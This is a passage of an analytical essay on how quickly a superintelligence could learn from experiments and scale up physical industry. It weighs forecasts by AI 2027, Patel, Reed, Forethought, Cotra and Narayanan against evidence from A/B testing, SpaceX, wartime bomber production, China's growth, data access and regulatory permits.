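where *ρ* measures how similar each user's behaviour is from one day to the next. Across 500 YouTube experiments, running a test for 14 days instead of one reduced the uncertainty about daily users by only 24%, because the people who visit on Monday are mostly the people who visit on Tuesday. This implies a *ρ* of about 0.55, at which even an endless test would reduce the uncertainty by only 26%. YouTube could get the benefit of the 14 days in a single day by including 73% more users.

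Companies wait mainly because people's behaviour changes over time. Customers shop differently at weekends, so ABTestly's *How long should you run an A/B test?* recommends at least one full week however much traffic a site has. People also click on things because they are new. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in what a social media site shows can take around a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. A more intelligent experimenter would still have to wait for people's habits to change.

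The early answer is usually right. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests that Sigerson and colleagues cite, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the exceptions can be harmful. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait for a random group of users, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and other items after a month, but was less active than other users after two years. A superintelligence that could tell which early results to trust would learn faster than the platforms do, but it would need some long experiments to learn how to tell.

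Few companies use these methods. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) followed 35,918 start-ups for more than three years, and only about 17% ever used an A/B testing tool. Those that did had 280% more page views than the others. Most of this gap arose because more successful companies were more likely to adopt testing. Comparing each company with its own past reduced the gain to 46%. Allowing for other software adopted at the same time reduced it to 11.8%, and allowing for each company's existing growth trend to 8.5%. The gain took about a year to appear.

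The version published in 2022, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports a much larger gain, 30% to 100% after a year of use. It suggests that companies benefit because testing becomes part of a broader strategy of developing and dropping products. On either estimate, adopting a much better way to learn didn't make start-ups close to ten times as successful, although page views are only an indirect measure of how fast a company learns.

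### SpaceX and its rivals

On Patel's podcast, Alexander argued that SpaceX, with limited resources, moved two to five times as fast as NASA, which few people in 2000 would have expected of anyone. Patel replied that SpaceX needed two decades of experiments, with some strange failures, to get from a small rocket to a very big one, and that others had been building rockets since at least the 1960s.

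SpaceX developed the first version of its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million. NASA estimated in 2011 that the same rocket would have cost $4 billion under its traditional methods (about 13 times as much), or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach (about 6 times as much). Since 2023, SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass sent into orbit each year, and over 99% of its Falcon missions succeed, according to Fortune (2026).

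Its advantage in time is smaller.

| Task | Faster | Slower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to first crew in orbit | SpaceX, 5.7 years | Boeing, 9.7 years | 1.7 |
| Founding to first orbit | SpaceX, 6.5 years | Rocket Lab, 11.6 years | 1.8 |
| Founding to first orbit | SpaceX, 6.5 years | Blue Origin, 24.4 years | 3.8 |
| New rocket to first flight | SpaceX's Falcon 9, 4.7 years | NASA's Space Launch System, 12.1 years | 2.6 |
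| New rocket to first flight | NASA's Saturn V, 5.8 years | NASA's Space Launch System, 12.1 years | 2.1 |

The first row is the fairest comparison, because NASA hired both companies on the same day in 2014 to carry astronauts to the same space station. The other pairs of companies had different plans and rockets of different sizes. Blue Origin, for instance, spent many years on a rocket that only reached the edge of space. The last row compares NASA with itself. It built the Moon rocket in half the time it later spent on the Space Launch System, mostly because it had far more money and political support in the 1960s. The range in the table is close to Alexander's two to five, but SpaceX's better learning can't explain all of it.

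SpaceX also left room for improvement. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in September 2008. On the second flight, fuel sloshed around in a tank until the rocket lost control. Engineers had ranked sloshing eleventh on their list of risks and had dealt with only the top ten. On the third flight, a new engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down, and the lower part of the rocket bumped into the upper part. Ground tests had missed this because air pressure at sea level hid such a weak push. SpaceX fixed the problem by waiting a few seconds longer before separating the two parts, and the next flight succeeded eight weeks later.

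A superintelligence might well have prevented both failures. If the second flight had succeeded, SpaceX would have reached orbit 18 months sooner, in about five years instead of six and a half. That is only 1.3 times as fast, because SpaceX took four years just to get its first rocket to the launch pad. To reach orbit in eight months, a superintelligence would have had to speed up design and construction about as much as testing.

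SpaceX's current project, the Starship rocket, supports Patel's side. In 2016 Elon Musk, the company's founder, presented the design that became Starship. By the spring of 2026 SpaceX had spent more than $15 billion on it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* (2026). About $3 billion of that was spent in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Yet in May 2026 Starship was still in flight testing. The twelfth test flight, which Tunguz (2026) lists as scheduled, was to come at least seven months after the eleventh, while SpaceX prepared a new version. American regulators had already raised the limit at its Texas site to 25 launches a year, so that limit can't explain the gap. SpaceX is perhaps the best engineering company in the world, with plenty of money and experience, and it has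 still needed about a decade for one very ambitious rocket.

### Bombers and China

*AI 2027* bases its one-year figure on the wartime conversion of American car companies to making bombers. Alexander counted about three years from the first decision to producing a bomber an hour, and said this was the fastest conversion he and his colleagues could find. He also called the process "a comedy of errors" and thought a superintelligence could avoid the errors and the bureaucracy.

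Ford began planning its Willow Run plant in Michigan in January 1941, finished its first complete bomber there in September 1942 and reached a bomber an hour in the spring of 1944. Ford built the plant on farmland, so it wasn't really a conversion of an existing factory.

Many of the mistakes were avoidable. Ford shaped parts with hard steel dies, which suit a car that stays the same for years, but the army kept changing the bomber and Ford had to remake many of the dies. There was also far too little housing near the plant, and workers kept leaving. Most of these problems slowed the second half of the project. If Ford had produced a bomber an hour as soon as it finished its first one, the project would still have taken 20 months. To finish in a year, a superintelligence would also have had to cut the time it took to build and equip the plant by two-fifths.

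It could save some of that time by buying existing factories. In January 1942, General Motors began converting car and parts plants to make naval aircraft. The first fighter flew about seven months later, using parts supplied by the original manufacturer. Output was still tiny at the end of the year. This makes Alexander's one-year timeline look possible for a first robot, but much less certain for mass production.

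Patel objected that bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander answered that wartime factories were also much simpler than modern car factories. Both are right, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. The more important difference may be that Ford was copying a bomber another company had already designed and flown. The wartime record shows how quickly people can learn to produce a known design, so it applies to robots only once a good enough robot exists.

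The same issue arises with China's whole economy. Alexander asked who would have predicted, when Deng Xiaoping began his reforms in the late 1970s, that China would be doing advanced biological research 20 or 30 years later. The World Bank's *World Development Report 1991* compared how long countries took to double output per person as they industrialised. Britain took 58 years from 1780, the United States 47 years from 1839, Japan 34 years from 1885, South Korea 11 years from 1966 and China 10 years from 1977.

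Patel's reply, that China could copy the West, fits this pattern well, because each country started with more to copy than the last and grew faster. But his objection is weaker for robots than for nanotechnology, because several companies were already making humanoid robots in 2025.

China's experience also shows that copying takes time. In 1978, Western textbooks already contained the answers to most of its technical problems, but it still needed decades to become a leader because it had to build factories, power stations and roads, and train hundreds of millions of workers. Copying an AI would avoid most of the training but little of the construction.

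### One founder and 10,000 parts

Alexander attributed SpaceX's speed to Musk's habit of asking every worker what a part is for and whether it could be made faster. He described the scarce input as "basically hours in Elon's day". Assigning a copy of a superintelligence to each of a rocket's 10,000 parts would remove this limit.

Musk's attention is certainly spread thin. If he worked 80 hours a week on nothing but the rocket, each of its 10,000 parts would get about 25 minutes a year. Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk has an example of what more attention can do. A supplier quoted $120,000 for a device that helped steer the upper part of Falcon 1. Musk gave an engineer, Steve Davis, a budget of $5,000 to make one, and after nine months Davis had a version that cost $3,900. Giving all 10,000 parts the same treatment would take 7,500 years of engineers' work, which no rocket company could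 afford. A million AIs could easily do it, working on all the parts at the same time.

Attention to every part should also prevent delays, because a rocket can't fly until all its parts are ready. If each of the 10,000 parts independently has a one in 10,000 chance of delaying the launch, the chance of launching on time is only 37%. If closer attention cut the risk for each part to one in 100,000, that chance would rise to 90%. Sloshing fuel was the kind of problem that goes unfixed before a launch because people are busy with ten others.

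However, Musk's attention can't explain everything about SpaceX. He bought Twitter in October 2022 and spent a lot of time running it, yet launches of SpaceX's Falcon rockets rose from 61 in 2022 to 134 in 2024. By then the company had thousands of people who knew how to launch a Falcon without him. His attention probably matters more for a new design like Starship.

NASA has plenty of managers, so more management attention isn't enough without good judgement and the authority to change things. Musk can overrule a department, drop a requirement or spend money on the spot. A copy of an AI that could only send suggestions to the department would achieve much less.

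Copies could also get in one another's way. If one makes a valve lighter, the pipe next to it may vibrate differently, and the copy in charge of the pipe has to start again. AIs could coordinate such changes much faster than human departments do, but the engine would still have to go back on the test stand. Ten thousand copies of Davis would likewise have needed nine months to develop Davis's device, less any time saved by thinking faster, because each copy would have had to build and test its own part. The attention argument is therefore a good reason to expect much cheaper rockets and fewer foolish delays, but a weaker reason to expect each part to need less testing.

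### From the best firm to a superintelligence

If the best company beats an ordinary one by a certain factor, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would beat the best company by at least that factor again. Kokotajlo's group used a similar step to define one of the milestones in its forecast of AI research, a superintelligent researcher that is ahead of the best human by twice the gap between a typical researcher at an AI company and the best one. This definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show what such a researcher could achieve in a factory.

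The best companies are probably far from the limit of how fast an organisation can learn. They lose lessons when staff leave, their departments hide bad news from each other, and they cannot copy their best engineer. A company staffed by AIs could avoid many of these problems even if the AIs were no cleverer than people.

However, repeating the gap once wouldn't make AI ten times faster than the best company. It would reduce ten years to about six if the gap is SpaceX's 1.7-fold lead over Boeing, or to two if it is Alexander's upper figure of five.

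A superintelligence may not be able to outpace the best company by the same factor that the best company outpaces an ordinary one. Suppose an ordinary company takes ten years to develop a rocket, with two years of unavoidable physical work and eight lost to mistakes, waiting and poor decisions. The best company removes three-quarters of the waste and finishes in four years, 2.5 times as fast. If a superintelligence then removed three-quarters of the remaining waste, it would finish in two and a half years, only 1.6 times as fast as the best company. Even with no waste, it would need two years. If the unavoidable work took only six months, however, a superintelligence that removed all the waste would be eight times as fast as the best company. Comparing the two companies can't show how much of the work is unavoidable, because they could take four and ten years in either case.

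People who cite success stories also tend to exaggerate the gap, since they choose the stories after seeing who won. If 1,000 equally skilled companies took ten years on average to finish a project, with a standard deviation of two years due entirely to luck, the fastest would typically finish in about three and a half years and look nearly three times as good as the average company. Many rocket companies failed around the time SpaceX succeeded, and SpaceX itself almost ran out of money after its third failure in 2008.

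Luck can't account for all of SpaceX's lead, because the company has succeeded with several different vehicles. But the gaps are smaller in comparisons that don't depend on picking a winner afterwards. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) had consultants spend months teaching standard management methods to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The 280% gap in the start-up study likewise shrank to around 10% once Koning and colleagues compared like with like.

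The objection matters less if we only want to show that something is possible. Ford did reach a bomber an hour in about three years, and a superintelligence could copy whatever worked, including the parts Ford discovered by luck. But the objection matters a lot for estimating how much further a superintelligence could go, because a lead that came from luck is not evidence of the value of greater skill.

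The size of the speed-up also depends on which company the AI is compared with. If the best company already learns 1.7 to 3.8 times as fast as its rivals, an AI that learned ten times as fast as the rivals would learn only 2.6 to 5.9 times as fast as the best company. An industry full of slow companies could therefore see a very large speed-up from an AI that learned only a few times as fast as SpaceX.

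## Whether AI gets access to the world it must learn from

SpaceX learns quickly partly because it owns its factory, keeps every reading from its rockets and has a licence to fly them. A superintelligence in a data centre would start with none of these. However good it was at learning, it would need things to learn from, and other people control most of them.

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) makes the fullest argument that a lack of access to the world would hold AI back. Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, thinks AI could automate AI research without quickly becoming superintelligent at much else. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He expects an isolated AI to keep raising its scores on tests inside the data centre while barely improving at the real tasks those tests are meant to measure.

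Kokotajlo asked Patel to assume superintelligence, so Reed is partly disputing that premise. But most of Reed's reasons would also apply to a superintelligence that had read everything but never made anything.

### Practice that nobody recorded

Reed starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it has had the chance to practise. As evidence, he points to its uneven abilities. Models that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam kept losing at noughts and crosses. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI. It describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Automated engineers could do this work much faster, but they would first have to see the model fail.

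Reed says that for most tasks, AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. Programming is an exception because a program is text, so the internet contains a vast record of the work itself. For tasks such as winning an election or negotiating a deal, the internet contains mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He guesses that without the internet, today's progress in coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are now where coding would have been without it.

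In his view, data efficiency doesn't solve this problem, because a learner that gets 1,000 times as much from each example still learns nothing without examples. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He doubts that a future model could design a better drone without advice from the front line or the chance to see its first prototypes crash.

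An AI that invented its own exercises would also have trouble telling whether it was improving. Reed notes that in one programming test, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. In a worse example from medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the AI Futures Project, describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

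Finally, Reed borrows an argument about markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want by what they buy, and until they buy something, the information doesn't exist for an AI to find. Reed's analogy is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, and his plans are worthless within five minutes because the game never goes as he imagined.

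### Do learning methods transfer?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers much of this by distinguishing a trained network from the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory.

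Forethought therefore expects AIs to develop a very data-efficient learning method during a software intelligence explosion, then use it to learn real jobs from about as much data as a person needs, or less. The AIs could develop the method on coding and mathematics, then test it on World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. They would also include a few real-world tasks, and keep adjusting the method until it transferred to these other domains.

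Forethought concedes that the first AIs to match people at AI research would probably still learn less from each example. They would make up for it by working faster, running in greater numbers and knowing more. Much of their knowledge would come from millions of human explanations of today's techniques, but no such explanations would exist for techniques the AIs had just invented. Training data would also get harder to improve once it was better than anything human experts could produce.

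These problems would slow an intelligence explosion, but Forethought argues that it would still accelerate. Suppose four successive improvements would otherwise take eight, four, two and one months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, the total rises from 15 months to 22.5, but each step still takes half as long as the last. This depends on the multiplier staying the same. If it doubled at every step, the steps would stop getting shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It is less sure about the period before the explosion, when a shortage of good training data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

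The three examples support less than Forethought needs. AlphaZero's method did transfer to Go, but AlphaZero then played 140 million games against itself, which would take 16,000 years at an hour per game. It could do this because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, which a welding shop doesn't have. The example therefore shows a method transferring between similar problems, but not learning from few examples.

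The transformer is a closer test, and at first it needed more data in its new field. When Google researchers applied it to image recognition in 2020, it did slightly worse than older, purpose-built networks if both were trained on 1.3 million images. It overtook them only when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. Other researchers largely closed the gap within months by improving the training, which supports Forethought's view that a method can be adjusted until it transfers. But those researchers could test their changes on images that had already been collected.

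Human learning is the most impressive example of transfer, because people can learn physics even though evolution did not select for that ability. However, in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei pointed out that people inherit a great deal from evolution, while a language model starts from random numbers. That inheritance developed in the physical world over hundreds of millions of years. Human learning then transferred from physical problems to abstract ones, whereas Forethought needs a method that transfers from abstract problems to physical ones.

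Better evidence came a few months after Reed wrote, when the best models learned the unfamiliar rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than ordinary people needed. This result makes it hard to argue that AI can be good only at what it has practised at length.

Success on digital tasks doesn't settle whether the same skill would work in a factory. Digital tasks tend to have quick results, a clear score and harmless mistakes. A learning method could succeed at hundreds of them because of those shared features and then do badly at something slow, noisy and dangerous. The few real-world tasks in Forethought's plan are therefore better evidence than a much larger number of extra digital ones.

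### A thousand workers with cameras

Even an excellent learner would need some record of real work. Forethought says that collecting it would not take long if the whole world cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras, giving AI 300 years of experience in that job within four months.

The cost of recording workers looks manageable. The US government lists 867 occupations, so recording 1,000 people in each would involve about 870,000 workers, roughly half a percent of the country's workforce. Paying each an extra $10,000 would cost under $9 billion. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data.

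Three hundred years of recordings spread across 1,000 people would teach an AI more about rare events than one long career would, since an emergency that a worker faces once in 40 years would appear about eight times. They would be worse for learning about slow consequences, because nobody would be on camera both when choosing a pump's design and when the pump wore out three years later. An AI would have to piece such stories together from older records. Forethought also accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the only person who does that job.

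Reed told Transformer that recording people would be much slower than this in practice. He considered TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, he suspects researchers would need months of data before they could begin. Their first attempt would then fail, and they would have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects these problems to add several years.

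Forethought and Reed disagree about how many rounds of recording and training the job would take. If each round took four months of recording and then two months of training, a job that worked the first time would take half a year, and one that needed five rounds in sequence would take two and a half years. A more data-efficient AI would need fewer rounds and could keep recording while it trained, so Reed's estimate of several years seems too pessimistic for a superintelligence. It may be about right for the less capable AI that comes just before it.

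Recordings of existing jobs would at best teach AI what people already know. AI could run a pump factory as well as the current staff, or better if it combined the best habits of all 1,000 employees. But it would still have to build and test any pump that nobody had made before.

### Who would sell

Forethought is less certain about whether companies will let AI record their work than about how long the recording would take. Many companies stay ahead because of what they know, and an AI trained on that knowledge could end up working for their competitors. Companies that sell AI to businesses now commonly promise never to train on their customers' data.

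Forethought offers two ways around this. AI trained on a company's data could be worth far more across the whole economy than the company could earn from that data, so an AI developer could pay the company more than all the profits it expects to make, perhaps in the developer's shares. If the owners still wanted to keep their advantage, the developer could train a model on their data that only their company could use.

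The exclusive deal seems more likely to persuade a reluctant owner, but it gives up one of AI's main advantages, that copies working for different companies can pool everything they learn. If the experience curve keeps its slope, as Davidson assumes, pooling the experience of ten equal companies would cut unit costs to about 46% of what each could achieve alone. Under exclusive deals, each company's AI would learn only from that company's output, much as human companies do now.

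Forethought admits that both kinds of deal could fail. Chief executives may want to keep running their own businesses or hold out for more money. They may not trust the developer to keep its promise, and employees may resist training their replacements. But Forethought thinks that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will find it very hard not to follow. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

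Competition makes it easier for an AI to get know-how when several companies have roughly the same knowledge. If ten pump makers could each teach an AI to make pumps, and each had a 20% chance of agreeing, there would be an 89% chance that at least one agreed. Access is harder when the AI needs every company to agree. If a robot required secret know-how from ten different suppliers, and each had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of getting all ten would be only 35%. Both figures assume that the companies decide independently. TSMC is a difficult case because few companies could teach an AI to make the most advanced chips.

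An AI developer that couldn't buy the knowledge could try to produce it. Reed suggests that a company like Anthropic might build its own factories and hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, so that it would own all the data. He still thinks this would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, because building factories takes time and a lot of money. This would also give whoever holds good industrial data today more bargaining power than they realise, and he gives Ukraine as an example of a country that already uses it.

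### What survives of Reed's argument

Reed is right that hardly anyone has recorded how most work is done, but people could change that in months if they agreed to. No learner can learn without data, which matters most for really new technology, because nobody can sell recordings of work that nobody has done. But a superintelligence would rarely start with no data. If it were designing a new drone, it would already know a lot about motors, batteries and earlier drones.

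His worry about misleading tests is well founded, although even a little real-world testing can help a lot. If two versions of a welding method succeed 50% and 60% of the time, an AI would need about 385 real attempts with each to be fairly sure of noticing the difference, by the usual statistical standards. A robot making 100 welds an hour could finish within a day. But Reed mentions Alexander's suggestion that the only real test of whether an AI can run a restaurant is to let it run one. The same comparison between two AI managers would take about 770 restaurants, each open long enough to succeed or fail. Isolation is therefore a serious problem mainly for tasks that take a long time or that people won't let the AI try.

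The argument about markets also holds for products that depend on what people like. The AI Futures Project points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how data-efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful from them. It probably wouldn't have to be very efficient, but the conversations show what people ask for, not what they would pay for. Website owners can find that out in weeks with A/B tests, while the makers of a new car or house would have to wait longer.

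This kind of information matters less for robots that build other robots, because their main customer would be a government or an AI company that can say what it wants. But the planner would still need to know whether a tonne of copper was worth more in motors or in power lines. Reed traces this original form of the argument to Ludwig von Mises, who held that a planner without market prices couldn't make such choices sensibly. In *AI 2027*, an AI acts as central planner for the new factories, but the factories trade with the ordinary economy. The AI could therefore use outside prices at first, and might later set up markets among its own copies.

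### What would change their minds

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Asterisk, April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed what evidence would settle this. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of the learning will have to happen in real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra thinks companies might avoid this by using games, simulations and their own internal work. She suggested that after ten million attempts at video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world tasks, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer.

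How useful the workers with cameras are depends on whether she is right. If each example were a week of a lawyer's work, 1,000 lawyers could record 10,000 examples in ten weeks, but they would need about 190 years to record ten million.

Narayanan said he would change his mind if learning from games transferred significantly to more open-ended tasks, or if simulations became truly convincing. The most convincing evidence would be a real-world ability developed entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. An agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably would also be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long. He had not yet seen any sign that extra computing power alone could make agents reliable.

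Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if outsiders could look inside the AI companies and see AIs leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. He would also take notice if a general-purpose personal assistant that worked without special preparation appeared in 2025 or 2026.

Cotra described a range of possible futures, from one where somebody invents a single brilliant algorithm in a basement to one where companies have to gather billions of data points for each job. She hoped for a future near the data-heavy end, because problems would then appear in small forms first, but she thought it plausible that we would end up close to the single-algorithm end. She never said outright what would change her mind, but if AI kept needing a large new dataset for every job, that would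 presumably count against her view.

Cotra also complained that she had found no good measurement of how efficiently AI learns, since it is hard to be sure that a model doesn't already know what it is supposed to be learning. ARC-AGI-3 has since provided one, and the result supports her position. The result doesn't meet Narayanan's main condition, because it shows only that AI can learn games. METR's visit to Anthropic let outsiders see some of what Cotra wanted them to see, but METR's published findings are mostly about the pace of AI research, not how much authority AIs have in the rest of the company.

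### Experiments on people

Narayanan told Cotra that how much harm mistakes do matters separately from how hard it is to collect data. He finds AI research assistants more useful than shopping agents because a bad report wastes a reader's time, while a bad purchase wastes money. He and Kapoor apply the same idea to whole societies. AI would probably have to experiment on people or organisations to discover new medicines or better economic policies, and they argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let such experiments grow rapidly for the sake of AI development.

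In 2020, tens of thousands of people volunteered to be deliberately infected with Covid so that researchers could test vaccines without waiting for people to catch the virus. The first such study began in March 2021 with 36 volunteers in London, after several vaccines were already in use. Researchers had willing volunteers and knew how to run the study, but approval came too late for it to speed up the first vaccines, and an AI that learned faster from experiments would have had to wait just as long.

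People allow many experiments when they don't notice them or the stakes seem low. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 users saw to learn whether this affected their mood. The results caused an outcry when they came out in 2014, and Facebook tightened its internal reviews. Online platforms still run thousands of experiments a year. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about medicine and economic policy, but their claim is too broad if it covers everything AI might learn from people.

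### Bold adopters and special zones

The AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious organisations, whereas the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may take decades to install an official AI tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group adds that its scenario relies mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the armed forces.

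Amodei's experience at Anthropic supports a weaker version of this. He told Patel that start-ups adopt the company's coding tool many months before a large food business does, because the food business needs approval from its lawyers and security staff. Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the models aren't good enough, since an AI can read a company's messages in minutes and should be easier to bring in than a new employee. Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast.

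However, a company can use AI widely without the AI learning much. When a doctor asks a chatbot about a treatment, the developer usually never finds out whether the patient recovered. To learn from the case, the AI would need the medical records and permission to use them. The bold-adopter argument works better for something like an electric motor, where one willing factory could run the experiments and everyone else could copy the result.

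Factories would also need land, power and permits, and the *AI 2027* scenario depends on rivalry between states to secure them. The United States and China each come to believe that the other is building terrifying weapons. To arm faster, both create special economic zones where officials waive red tape and AI directs the construction. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, says he expects enormous pressure to do this because whoever builds such an economy first would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

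Special economic zones have been fairly successful. Deng Xiaoping made Shenzhen one of China's first in 1980, when it was a fishing village. Castillo (2026), in *The driverless taxis, robots and tech companies in APEC host city Shenzhen*, describes a city of more than 18 million people with self-driving taxis. In 2022 Shenzhen used its special powers to pass rules that let cars operate with nobody in the driver's seat, among the first of their kind in China. But although a government can waive a rule in a day, the factories still have to be built, and Shenzhen grew over more than four decades.

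Tesla's factories give a rough idea of how much time friendlier rules can save. The company broke ground in Shanghai in January 2019, with strong official support, on a site that became part of a free-trade zone that summer. It delivered the first cars at the end of December. Near Berlin, it began clearing trees in February 2020 and delivered the first cars in March 2022, less than three weeks after it got its final permit. The Shanghai factory took about half as long. The pandemic caused some of the difference, so the rules may have accounted for less than a factor of two. Even in Shanghai, Tesla took most of a year to start delivering a car it already made elsewhere.

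The scenario treats medicine differently. In 2028, the American regulator receives new drugs every week and approves them at unprecedented speed, but the process is still "excruciatingly slow". Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore seem to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the need for permission would limit progress in medicine, and disagree with them mainly about factories. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two sides still differ on the overall pace. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect rapid acceleration around the time AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth.

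Rivalry between states could also give way to an agreement. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan that Kokotajlo's group has since published and would prefer. In the plan, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year, so the group evidently thinks governments could give AI a great deal of access without racing each other.

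### Which limits better learning can ease

An AI that learns more from each example needs less access to the world, but it still needs some. The table separates what an AI could achieve by learning better from what someone else would have to allow.

| Limit | What better learning could do | What else would be needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs many examples of a task | Remove most of the limit | Some examples |
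| Nobody has recorded the work | Reduce the recording needed | Workers and employers who agree to record it |
| Tests in the data centre are misleading | Reduce the number of real checks | Access to some real tasks |
| Nobody knows what customers will buy | Reduce the number of trial sales | Real customers |
| A company keeps its know-how secret | Sometimes rediscover it | Otherwise, the owner's agreement or a rival's |
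| An experiment could harm people | Reduce the number of participants | Volunteers and official approval |
| A factory needs a permit | Very little | A decision by officials or a change in the law |

How much a permit slows the AI depends on whether it needs one for the whole project or one for every round. The AI in the earlier example needs four rounds to build a pump and finishes in 24 weeks, about eight times as fast as the human team. If officials took six weeks to approve each round, the AI would need 48 weeks and the human team 320, so the AI would still be more than six times as fast. If they instead took 26 weeks to approve the whole project before it began, the AI would need 50 weeks and the team 226, so the AI would be about 4.5 times as fast. Its advantage would shrink more in this case because both would wait the same 26 weeks, however many rounds they needed.

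A superintelligence might be good at getting permission. The AI Futures Project expects it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. Some of this could be ordinary work, such as writing a complete application overnight and answering an official's questions within minutes, which would help where paperwork causes the delay. It could not by itself shorten a legal waiting period, such as the 30 to 60 days that American agencies usually give the public to comment on a proposed rule. The AI could advise politicians to abolish such periods, but they would have to agree.

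## From the parts to a forecast

Forecasts based on these arguments have different starting points and endpoints. *AI 2027* allows about a year from when superintelligences first seek robots to when factories make a million of them a month. Patel's date of 2040 is for something harder, a robot economy that would keep going if every human died. Kokotajlo rounded the wait to ten years, but early 2028 to 2040 is nearer twelve. Amodei and Forethought forecast amounts of progress instead of numbers of robots. Cotra's forecast is the boldest. According to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), she argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

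| Forecast | Made | Starts from | Ends at | Time between | Assumed learning advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence that wants robots | A million robots a month | About 1 year | More per experiment than the best human; no figure |
| Patel | April 2025 | Superintelligence with political support | A robot economy that needs no humans | 10 to 12 years | The same, because Kokotajlo asked him to assume it |
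| Amodei | October 2024 | A data centre of AIs cleverer than the best scientists | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology | 5 to 10 years | At least ten times as many major discoveries a year |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | March 2025 | AI that can do human research | A century of technological progress | 10 years or less | Far more research effort; no figure per experiment |
| Cotra | By July 2026 | A vast population of superhuman AIs | Nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft | 1 to 2 years | Invents "radically faster" than people; no figure |
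| Kokotajlo, to 80,000 Hours | Late 2025 | Superintelligence that turns to robotics | A robot economy | Months | No new figure |

Only Amodei quantifies the advantage, and he estimates discoveries per year, not learning per experiment. The scenario's one-year figure is the three years of the bomber conversion divided by three. Alexander put only about a 20% chance on events moving that fast, and he was defending that pace as a possibility to prepare for.

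### Robots that make robots

Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought essay on the industrial explosion comes closest to deriving a date from a learning rate. It begins by estimating, in two ways, how long robots would take to double in number using today's technology if AI did all the thinking.

The first is about factories. American manufacturers own about two dollars of buildings and machinery for every dollar of value they add in a year. If all that value went into new factories, the factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman managers could cut this doubling time by a factor of two to four.

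The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works day and night and is twice as productive as an average manual worker, so it does about $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But the factories that make the robots take more than a few weeks to build, which lengthens the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers then shorten it to about one year. For comparison, the number of robots in the world took six years to double last time, while the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

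Learning then speeds up the doubling, because the growth rate doubles each time the cost of a robot halves. On Davidson and Hadshar's range, that takes one to five doublings. If it takes three, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

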